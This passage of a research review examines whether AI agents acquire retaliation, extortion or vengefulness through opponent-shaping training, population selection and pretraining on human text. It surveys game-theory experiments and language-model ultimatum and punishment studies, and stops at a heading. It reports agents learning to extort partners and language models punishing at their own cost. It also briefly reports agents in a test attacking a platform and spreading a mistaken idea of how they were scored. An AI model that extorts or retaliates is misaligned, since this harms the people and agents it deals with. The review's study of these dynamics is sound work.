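The −2 is the immediate loss from rejecting, and the positive term is the gain from making the proposer less greedy. When p and ℓ are both one half, the gain exceeds the loss if η is above 1/2. When only 1 percent of offers are low, η would have to exceed 6.4, because a proposer that rarely makes low offers has little left to learn. A responder trained this way could acquire a threat while proposers were still testing it, then slowly lose it once they rarely made low offers.

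Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other's last move) with a probability of 81 percent. Independent learners averaged −1.98 and played it with a probability of 21 percent. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 66 percent.

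In the Coin Game, an agent loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its color. Independent learners took coins of either color, while about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own color. That figure dropped to about 60 percent when the LOLA agents had to infer each other's parameters from behavior.

LOLA models the other agent as an independent learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each agent updates as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return.

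### Learning to extort

Agents that can influence how others learn may use this ability to extort them. An extorter cooperates often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but defects often enough to keep the larger share. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents trained to maximize their reward over many successive games learned to extort independent learners. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

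Agents learned to cooperate in training pools that contained both independent learners and learning-aware agents, while pools of learning-aware agents alone remained in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues also attribute LOLA's success to a balance between extorting the other agent and yielding to it. When they made LOLA agents look 20 learning steps ahead instead of a few, the balance failed. The agents tried to extort each other, and both received low rewards.

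In another of their games, two agents harvested apples and cleaned a polluted river, and each could temporarily freeze the other by "zapping" it. Learning-aware agents zapped each other less as training went on. Taking into account how others learn can therefore reduce aggression as well as increase it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results without any special term for the other agent's learning. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they faced. Both an ordinary independent-learning method and a method that plans with a predictive model led to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were playing, or removed the fixed strategies,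 the agents ended in mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues then separated the process into stages. An agent trained only against varied fixed strategies learned to adapt to its partner within a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The extorter earned about 1.25 points per round with the independent-learning method and about 0.9 with the planning method, compared with 1 point for mutual cooperation. When two extorters trained against each other, they moved toward cooperation, though some pairs using the independent-learning method later fell back into defection.

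The frozen agent was vulnerable to extortion because it looked for the best reply to its partner's behavior, like a responder who accepts 2 because the alternative is 0. Training with varied partners taught agents both to extort and to give in to extortion. Extortion differs from revenge because the extorter withholds cooperation to increase its own reward over the remaining rounds. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would withhold cooperation if doing so lowered that reward.

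### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Language models cooperate to some extent before this kind of training, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove that tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open models on three repeated games, with each agent improving only its own reward, and all the models became greedy.

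Piche and colleagues then used an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the average alternative. Let A₁ be the agent's own advantage and A₂ its partner's. The method reinforces an action in round t according to

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k)A₁(k)]

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ gives recent rounds more weight. If the agent has recently done well, the added term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt its partner.

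In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave 3 points per round and mutual defection gave 1, models trained with the full method averaged 2.96, while those trained without the added term averaged 1.0. The table shows results for Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players exchange messages and then claim shares of coins that they value differently. "Cooperative" agents were trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards.

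| Agent | Partner | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

In one game, an Advantage Alignment agent answered a greedy claim with a greedy claim of its own and returned to cooperation after its partner did. New agents trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it, whereas those trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. However, two of eight Advantage Alignment training runs ended in greedy play, and the agents also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated.

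The formula can also favor retaliation at a loss. Suppose a responder in a repeated ten-unit game receives an offer of 2 in the last round. Rejecting it lowers the responder's payoff by 2 and the proposer's by 8. If the responder's earlier advantages, weighted as in the formula, add up to −S, the added term favors rejection by 8βγS, which outweighs the loss of 2 when βγS is above 1/4. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, S has to exceed only about 0.56 units, though the exact figure depends on how the rewards are scaled.

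This method assumes that the partner tends to choose actions with a high expected return, and that return depends on how the agent will respond later. The training signal therefore includes the value a threat has before the partner acts. As a result, the method could train a responder to reject in a last round, when rejection can no longer improve any offer. In a single encounter there are no earlier rounds, so the added term is zero and training again favors acceptance.

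Other research on shaping between language models is just beginning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of the subject, reports that language model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone.

### From repeated play to single encounters

The prisoner's dilemma experiments provide little evidence about willingness to retaliate at a loss, because defection scores higher in any single round. In the game used by Piche and colleagues, a player who defects against a defector gets 1 point instead of 0, whereas a responder who rejects a low offer immediately loses 2 units. Weis and colleagues also measured play over 100 rounds, and Piche and colleagues over 10, so retaliation could bring gains later in the game. An agent that retaliates only for those later gains is a bluffer, like the weak chain store.

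A two-round version of the ten-unit game shows why training might nevertheless leave more than a bluff. Suppose the first offer is always 2. If the responder rejects it, the second offer is 5, and if the responder accepts it, the second offer is 2 again. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the responder rejects an offer of 2 in the first and second rounds. Rejecting at first brings 5 in total and accepting brings at most 4, so training on the total reward raises p₁. The gradient for the second round is

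−2(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)

which favors acceptance but vanishes as p₁ approaches 1. A responder that always rejects the first low offer never receives another, so training no longer tests what it would do in the last round. If both probabilities start at 50 percent, p₂ is down to about 19 percent by the time p₁ reaches 99. If both start at 90 percent, p₂ is still about 88 percent at that point.

A single encounter is both a first round and a last round. A network that has learned to reject low offers at the beginning of a game and accept them at the end could do either in a single encounter, depending on which features of the situation its behavior relies on. If it cannot tell the rounds apart, it has the same probability of rejecting a low offer in both, and in this example training increases that probability from any starting point above 1/4. The network would then reject low offers in single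 encounters too. Human revenge against strangers may likewise be a habit from repeated dealings, though the evidence is mixed.

Macé and colleagues suggest another reason for carry-over. It might be simpler for a network to represent a wish to punish defectors than to calculate in each case whether punishment will benefit the agent. An agent with such a wish would also retaliate in single encounters. This idea about simplicity is a conjecture, and the experiments on repeated games do not test it.

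Studies of the ultimatum game mostly suggest that retaliation is instrumental. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. Two programs took turns as proposer and responder, and fair offers became common when the programs gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports the same tendency in a version with many players on a grid. If fairness depends on the value of future rewards, it should weaken when there are none to gain.

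Fair offers can also arise when proposers care only about their own payoff, if the responder has some other motive. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), only the responder received an extra reward for fairness. As that reward became more important, the population moved from completely unfair to fully fair offers. But the researchers supplied this motive, so training did not have to produce it.

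Training directly on single encounters could remove a carried-over habit, but only if the training includes provocations. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that language models rarely reached a Nash equilibrium in games played once, but did so much more often after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). In the ten-unit game, however, offering 5 and planning to reject 2 is a Nash equilibrium. A model could play this equilibrium perfectly and still retaliate the first time it gets a low offer.

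### How far frontier models train with other agents

Piche and colleagues describe current AI agents as products of single-agent training, which treats other agents as part of a fixed environment. In *Stronger Together*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise describe reinforcement learning as underexplored for teams of language models that learn from games or tasks they have just attempted together.

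Some large models now learn to work with other agents. Schmid, in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, explains that Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, to divide a task among subagents that work in parallel. Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes a much smaller model that learned to direct a pool of other companies' models, including GPT-5. OpenAI offers a similar feature with its GPT-5.6 models and several newer ones, in which a main agent delegates work to subagents, but its documentation doesn't explain how the models learned to delegate.

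The agents in these systems work on the same task, so none of them gains by threatening another. Such training might teach a model when to trust a subagent's work, but it does little to teach deterrence. Companies may also train models in negotiations or other conflicts of interest without saying so. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* notes that OpenAI revealed little about how it built the GPT-5.6 models. If most of the multi-agent training for frontier models is cooperative, they rarely encounter hostile offers from other agents in training, and their responses to such offers will depend mainly on what they learned elsewhere, including from human text.

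## Selection among populations of AI agents

Outer-loop selection means choosing among trained agents based on their results instead of adjusting one agent by gradient steps. Unlike an ordinary policy gradient, it takes into account the better offers a responder receives in later games because of its earlier rejections.

Selection among AI agents can take many forms. In population-based training, many agents learn at the same time, and the training program regularly replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In a tournament, agents play each other and the winners supply the next generation. Companies retire models that perform badly, customers switch to agents that get them better deals, and agents that exchange messages can copy each other's instructions.

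### What a comparison of whole agents can reward

Suppose a company tests two versions of a negotiating agent as responders in the ten-unit game. One accepts every offer and the other rejects offers of 2. Proposers offer 2 to both at first, but offer 5 to the rejecting version after seeing it reject 30 times. After n games, where n is more than 30, the accepting version has earned 2n units and the rejecting version 5(n − 30), so the rejecting version is ahead once n exceeds 50. The company would keep the accepting version if it compared them after 40 games, but the rejecting version if it waited for 1,000.

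In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compare training by gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. They think human evolution plausibly selected for vengefulness and for spite toward outsiders, and that competitive training could do the same in AI systems. They see this danger especially where developers score agents relative to each other or give them directly opposed goals. But they consider gradient descent the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, and they cite mainly theoretical support for the danger.

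They also call vengefulness a crude way to sustain cooperation, since carefully measured punishment would waste less. Selection might favor such moderation too. In the ten-unit game, a responder who rejects an offer of 2 with probability 0.4 deters proposers who know this, because offering 2 then earns them only 4.8 on average. If proposers offer 2 by mistake one time in ten, this responder averages 4.62, while one who always rejects that offer averages 4.5.

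### Copying, design and speed

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that agents built on large language models (LLMs) meet the three conditions for evolution because they differ in behavior, they pass behavior on, and users and companies favor the agents that do their tasks well.

What AI agents pass on differs from genes, however. A copy of a neural network includes everything the original has learned, and an agent can adopt an idea from an unrelated agent in a single message. Chassang (2026) gives an example in *Interactive Alignment*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The agents exchanged findings on a message board. One of them passed on a mistaken idea of how the test was scored, and a later agent accepted it. Ideas spread among the agents, but there is no sign that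 the agents made full copies of themselves.

Copying can also make a threat easier to establish. A hot-tempered person has to build his own reputation, but if thousands of copies of an agent behave alike, proposers can learn from one copy's rejection what to expect from the rest.

Unlike natural selection, developers can remove a trait they dislike even if it raises an agent's score. But they have to notice the trait first, and a tendency to retaliate can be hard to notice because an agent whose threats work rarely has to carry them out.

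AI agents can also change much faster than organisms. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can rewrite and recombine software almost at will and that agents can change their behavior within a conversation. Fast change doesn't necessarily favor agents that carry out threats. If the company in the example replaced its agents every 40 games, no version would last long enough to benefit from rejecting low offers.

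### Evolving what agents want

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) built a machine counterpart of the indirect evolutionary approach in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*. Fifty agents learned by reinforcement to collect apples in groups of five. In one game, apples stopped growing back where agents picked too many. In another, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean up waste, which brought them no reward. Agents could also "tag" each other, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

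Each agent learned from its game score plus an internal reward. A very small neural network calculated this reward from how well each player had recently done or, in another version, expected to do. An agent's internal reward could therefore rise or fall when others did well. Over a longer period, selection changed the internal rewards based only on game scores.

When groups formed at random and each agent had its own internal reward, these rewards tended to become selfish. In the cleaning game, these agents did no better than agents without internal rewards, whose total score ended near zero. In the other game they did only moderately better. Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents mostly met each other, and also when all five players shared one internal reward that was selected according to the group's total score.

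This fits the theory of hidden preferences, because agents could not see each other's internal rewards.

In the game where agents could pick too many apples, agents with their own internal rewards tagged others more often than agents with the most successful shared reward did. This is poor evidence of revenge, because the internal reward depended on how well each player was doing and received no direct information about who had tagged whom. It could therefore produce envy more easily than a grudge. Tagging also barely helped an agent's rank in the population, since it lowered the agent's own score by 1 point and the average score of the other 49 agents by 50/49, or about 1.02.

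### Evolving how agents learn

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), selection acts on learning rules instead. A selfish learner adopts any small change in strategy that raises its own payoff. A learner using the alternative rule mostly tries to raise the two players' combined payoff when their payoffs are about equal, and to narrow the gap when they are not.

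In the main example, each player can repeatedly give up 1 unit so that the other gets 2. Pairs of selfish learners that started with random strategies ended up cooperating only about 6 percent of the time. When one player used the fairer rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. That player learned to cooperate only if its partner did, so a selfish partner did better by cooperating.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread. If players could revise their strategies fewer than about 20 times before selection, selfish learning took over. With slightly more revisions, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start. With more than about 60, the fairer rule could take over even if only one in a thousand players started with it. As with the negotiating agents, the result depends on how long agents learn before selection. Selfish learning could still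 persist in games where selfish learners already achieved a high combined payoff, even if they divided it unequally.

The fairer rule can lead to punishment, because a player who is behind will accept a loss if it makes the partner lose more. But the player is responding to inequality, whether or not the partner has done anything wrong.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. In the last three rounds, people cooperated 85 percent of the time with a generous program but only 33 percent of the time with an extortionate one, although full cooperation would have earned them the most against either. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer. People may therefore be less willing to lose money to punish an AI agent than to punish another person.

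### Farms that refuse to trade

Chassang's paper is mainly about whether AI agents could keep each other generous toward humans. In his model, half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and an agent manages each farm. Every round, each barley farm meets a hops farm. If both managers agree to trade, both get beer; otherwise neither does. Each manager then gives part of the beer to humans and invests the rest. Some farms close and new ones replace them, and managers win the new farms in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the winner's "constitution", a short list of written principles. Trading partners can see each other's constitutions before they decide.

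Generosity alone disappears quickly. Suppose 99 farms give half their beer to humans and one gives nothing, so the selfish farm invests twice as much as each of the others. If 40 of the 100 farms change hands every round, as in Chassang's simulations, the number of selfish farms at first grows by about 40 percent per round. Ignoring random variation, selfish farms are in the majority after 15 rounds.

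Competition between groups of farms would not save generosity either, because beer given to humans never helps the farms that gave it.

A rule against trading with selfish farms removes their advantage as long as most farms follow it. But a farm that gives to humans and trades with anyone does at least as well as the enforcers, so enforcement can fade, just as a plan to reject low offers can fade when no one makes them. Chassang shows that adding more rules does not solve the problem. A second rule can forbid trade with farms that don't enforce the first, and a third can protect the second, but no rule protects the last one.

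A recursive rule closes this gap by requiring trading partners to have the same rule. Suppose that a share ε of farms are selfish, while the rest are enforcers, which follow the recursive rule and give away a share s of their beer. On average, an enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − ε) and a selfish farm invests ε. If s is one half, enforcers invest more than selfish farms as long as less than a third of all farms are selfish.

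Beyond that point, the rule harms the farms that follow it, because they refuse more and more trades and still give away half of their beer. Enforcers could spread again only if they made up more than two thirds of the farms. In a population of ten, Chassang's formulas give a lone selfish farm a 2.6 percent chance of taking over from enforcers, and a lone enforcer a 0.005 percent chance of taking over from selfish farms. If new types appear rarely, and equally often in both directions, the population is selfish more than 99.8 percent of the time.

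Chassang's "pragmatic" enforcers avoid this trap by behaving like selfish farms when they are in the minority. They start refusing to trade with other types only when they make up at least half of the population. If they are to eventually give away half of their beer, they must give none until they make up at least two thirds. This way, they never invest less than selfish farms do. In a population of these two types, every farm is a pragmatic enforcer at least half the time when new types are rare. However, humans get nothing while these farms are in the minority.

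### The farms in simulation

Chassang tested these ideas by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna manage 100 farms for 100 rounds. He did ten runs with each constitution, and every farm in a run started with that constitution. Pragmatic farms based their strictness on the average share given to humans in the previous round, and they never cut their own giving below 30 percent. The table shows averages over whole runs.

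| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Amount given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, no enforcement | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Simple enforcement | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The recursive rule kept farms generous for longer than simple enforcement did, but generosity then collapsed more steeply. The rule blocked so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer in total. Pragmatic enforcement gave them about a quarter more than either of the other two enforcement rules did, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, produced the same ranking.

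Generosity declined under all four constitutions. Under the first three, only about 6 percent of beer went to humans in the last 20 rounds. Farms were still refusing a considerable share of trades then, even though much of the generosity that refusals were meant to protect had disappeared.

Random changes to the constitutions contributed to the decline, along with selection. Each farm's constitution had ten slots for principles, and each round there was a one-in-four chance that the language model would overwrite one of them. At that rate, half of all lines of descent would lose any given principle within about 27 rounds, even without selection. Chassang chose high rates of change to save computing costs. The enforcers' constitutions repeat the idea of giving to humans, which may have helped it survive the rewriting.

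Refusing to trade resembles rejecting an offer of 2, because both sides lose a possible gain, but it is not revenge. The refusing farm reacts to its partner's principles rather than to a wrong it has suffered, and it needs no wish to cause harm. In Chassang's theoretical model, refusal also doesn't deter anyone. A selfish farm cannot reform to win back its partners, so selection has to remove it, whereas vengefulness is an advantage because it changes what others choose to do.

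### Selection by users and markets

AI agents can also spread because people choose to use them, but the agents that spread are not necessarily the most useful. In a 2024 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, machines that contain AI reproduce themselves. AI that promotes itself can then spread at the expense of efficient production, especially if it is not fully transparent, as Ao and Wu (2026) explain in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

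Ao and Wu study selection among people who each choose an AI agent to act for them. Two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once. In the paper's numerical example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish. Others enjoy mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they expect the other person to do so. People can't see which type the other person is, but they can see whether the other person is using a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an AI without this restriction.

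Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half of the population is willing to cooperate. The moral AI lowers this threshold to one sixth. Suppose 40 percent of people are willing. In equilibrium, 70 percent of them use the moral AI, and the willing cooperators earn about 1.31 on average, more than the 1 everyone would earn without it. But selfish people earn 2.12, because they can exploit anyone whose AI must cooperate. The share of willing cooperators therefore shrinks until it reaches one sixth, when nobody uses the moral AI any more.

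Letting people refuse to deal with each other can prevent this. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so selfish people have no advantage. Ao and Wu show that there are also equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

In the ten-unit game, an agent that visibly rejects low offers earns its user 5 instead of 2 and, unlike an agent committed to cooperating, does not expose the user to exploitation. People who want only money would have a reason to choose it, so a market could favor retaliating agents even if none of their users were vengeful. But users may not recognize the benefit, because they can see the deals their agent turned down but not the low offers it deterred. A user who judged the agent by its lost deals might drop it even though it was earning more.

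### Tournaments among language models

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment on selection among language model agents. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, but donors had information about how recipients had treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

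The experiment ran for ten generations. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude populations benefited. Their strategies for punishing agents that gave too little became more elaborate over the generations. This shows that punishment grew under selection, but not necessarily that the agents became vengeful. They did not know when the game would end, so punishing might always have brought a later gain. A language model also generated the new strategies from the old ones, so they may partly reflect the model's judgment of what makes a good strategy.

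Later tournaments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote complete strategies after being prompted to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers turned these strategies into programs and examined which ones took over as more successful strategies spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied the method to newer models. With strategies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggression prevailed in up to 77 percent of runs that began with an unequal mix of attitudes. With GPT-5.4 Mini, cooperation prevailed in 70 percent of runs under one prompting method. The outcome depended more on the model's developer than on any other factor the study measured. An aggressive strategy in this game may exploit others rather than retaliate, so these results don't show whether selection favored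 retaliation.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) included agents assigned to punish. When the researchers let the language model set the size of the punishments, defectors took over by the second round of selection, apparently because the punishments were too mild. When the researchers set heavier punishments, the population moved to cooperative strategies.

### Vengefulness as an inherited trait

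No known study has shown selection making AI agents vengeful. The closest experiments derive from a 1986 simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes the simulation, in which 20 simple agents inherited levels of boldness (readiness to cheat) and vengefulness (readiness to punish cheats at a loss to themselves). At first, vengefulness made cheating unprofitable. But punishing put agents at a disadvantage, so vengefulness became rare, cheating returned and the norm against it collapsed.

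Axelrod then had agents also punish those who failed to punish cheats, and selection favored vengefulness. This worked because one inherited trait controlled both kinds of punishment. If the two kinds can evolve separately, the readiness to punish non-punishers declines, as Chassang's last rule does.

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) repeated the simulation with seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent's prompt gave it a score for vengefulness and another for boldness. Agents could gain about 30 points by cheating on a test. They then discussed the results, and during the discussion an agent could give up 20 points to make another lose 90. After each round of the game, the two highest scorers left two copies each, the three in the middle left one each, and the two lowest left none.

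Over 40 generations, average vengefulness fluctuated around the middle of the scale instead of rising. Horiguchi and colleagues suggest that a balance between the two traits is important for survival. Mutation could have produced the same pattern, because one agent in each generation received a random new score for one trait, and random scores average out to the middle of the scale. Punishing also generally did not improve an agent's rank, because the punisher lost 20 points while the other six agents lost an average of 15.

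The experimenters also told each agent how vengeful to be, so the experiment tests whether selection preserves vengefulness once agents have it, but not whether training or competition would create it.

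## Fairness and revenge that language models learn from human text

Language models can learn to retaliate without training in a contest that rewards retaliation. They are first trained to predict text that people wrote, and people sometimes take revenge even when it leaves them worse off. To predict such text well, a model has to learn when people retaliate, whatever made them vengeful. Whether the model itself retaliates depends on its later training and on the situation.

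### Learning revenge by prediction

In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Suppose many texts describe a responder who receives an offer of 2 out of 10 units, and he rejects it in a share h of them. Let p = σ(θ) again be the probability of rejection, this time as the model predicts it. The gradient with respect to θ is then

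h − p

so training moves p toward h and stops there. The 2 units that a rejecter gives up don't appear in this formula, whereas in reinforcement learning they pushed p down whenever low offers occurred. In human experiments, about half of responders reject offers below 20 percent, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. A model trained on an accurate record of those experiments would predict rejection about half the time.

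Training text is not an accurate record of behavior. It includes novels and online arguments, where revenge may be more common than in daily life, and economics textbooks that explain why a rational responder accepts a low offer. A model's prediction depends on which of these sources the preceding text resembles.

A model can more easily predict what an angry person will do if it represents the person's anger, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they cannot specify how this character should behave in every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people and fictional characters. How to respond to betrayal could be one of those gaps if developers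 never train the assistant on it.

### How tuning can weaken, redirect or preserve it

After pretraining, developers tune a model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. A common method rewards highly rated answers but penalizes departures from the original model. At the optimum of this method, the odds of rejecting an offer are

tuned odds = original odds × exp[(R_reject − R_accept)/β]

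where R is the reward that each answer earns from the ratings and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model rejects half the time. If acceptance earns 2β more than rejection, the tuned model rejects about 12 percent of the time. If both earn the same, it still rejects half the time, and if rejection earns 2β more, it rejects about 88 percent of the time. Tuning that includes no provocations has no direct effect on these odds, though updates made for other situations may change them. Tuning could also redirect retaliation, for example if raters dislike a model that avenges itself but approve of one that stands up for others.

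*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has only gone through pretraining, and a tuned version from the same developer. The study measured how well each model's probabilities predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, including bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, tuned models did better about four times as often as base models. Tuned models also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had anything to react to.

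Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions toward behavior that people endorse and away from reciprocity and retaliation. Prompt format does not explain the result, because base models predicted better than tuned ones by about five to one even when both received identical prompts. Asking the models to take on an emotional character did not remove the difference either. But the study measured predictions of human behavior in general, not just retaliation, and how well a model predicts people's retaliation does not establish whether it would retaliate itself.

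### Tests for genuine retaliation

A model that retaliates may be making an instrumental threat, like the weak chain store, or it may have a vengeful disposition. It may also have learned a rule such as "punish unfairness" and apply it without weighing the consequences. These three possibilities lead to different behavior when punishing has no future benefit or requires the model to give up more.

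| Situation | Instrumental threat | Vengefulness | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the last round | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Nobody else will find out | Stops, unless it could still change the offender's behavior | Continues | Continues |
| The offender cannot change its behavior | Stops, unless it could deter others | Continues | Continues |
| Punishing becomes more expensive | Stops once the loss exceeds the expected gain | Becomes rarer or milder | Hardly changes |

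A single anonymous encounter combines the first three tests. The fourth test is not conclusive on its own, because vengeful people also take less revenge when they would lose more by it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* similarly recommends distinguishing agents that follow social norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them from agents that follow them without such calculation.

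When a model punishes at a loss to itself, this is stronger evidence of a disposition to punish if the user told it to maximize its own payoff than if the user gave it no goal.

### Punishment on behalf of strangers

The largest experiment of this kind put language models in the position of a bystander. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The researchers created 1,017 agents from each model. Each agent's prompt described one human participant's age, gender and scores on psychological tests, including one that measured sensitivity to injustice, among other details.

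In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. The split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in the first player's favor. The participant had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Every round involved new players, so punishing could not improve anyone's later behavior toward the participant.

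All four models punished more often than people did. At average levels of unfairness and cost, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished half the time, a model with 12 times the odds would punish 92 percent of the time, and one with 45 times the odds would punish 98 percent of the time.

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models punished much more at 16:14 than at 15:15, but about equally from 16:14 to 20:10. So the models often took away all 16 points from a player who had kept just one point more than a fair share.

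The models were also generally less sensitive to the cost of punishing. Among people, raising the cost by about 2.9 points cut the odds of punishing by more than half. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two but still less sensitive than people.

The models punished in single encounters, so a threat meant to change later behavior is a poor explanation. The jump in punishment at 16:14 and the weak response to cost look more like a fixed rule than vengefulness, which would normally grow with the offense. The models were also not the ones wronged, so the experiment tested norm enforcement rather than revenge.

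Participants rated their emotions after seeing each split. More negative ratings went with more punishment, and the correlation was much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) and DeepSeek-R1 (−0.62) than in people (−0.19). Both people and models punished less when the researchers left out the questions about emotion. Liu and colleagues argue that this means the models did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text. But a model that had only learned to continue text as a person would might well punish less without the questions too, because a character who has just reported being upset is more likely to punish.

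### Low offers to the model itself

Older models seemed more tolerant when the low offer was made to them. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for *LLM economicus?* They fitted the models' choices in the ultimatum game to a formula in which a player with payoff x, facing another with payoff y, values the outcome at

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. This β is unrelated to the penalty in tuning. In the ten-unit game, accepting 2 while the proposer keeps 8 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder, who therefore rejects the offer if α is above 1/3.

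Ross and colleagues found that the models generally showed less envy and more guilt than people did. The models accepted lower offers and made more generous ones. The exception was Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. Its rejections are hard to interpret as revenge because it treated fair and unfair offers alike.

The low envy in this study and the frequent punishment in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would fit the idea that tuning makes models retaliate less for wrongs against themselves and more for wrongs against others. But the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so the contrast could have other causes.

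There is little evidence on more recent models. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes a follow-up test of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano, with ten ultimatum games per condition. For three of the four models, a measure labeled "AC", apparently the acceptance rate, was at least 80 percent in nearly all conditions and mostly 100 percent. For the fourth, it fell as low as 30 percent, but with proposers that were supposed to be selfless, so these rejections are doubtful evidence of revenge for greed. Ten games are also too few to rule out a true rejection rate as high as 26 percent, even when a model accepted every offer.

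### A betrayal and a last round

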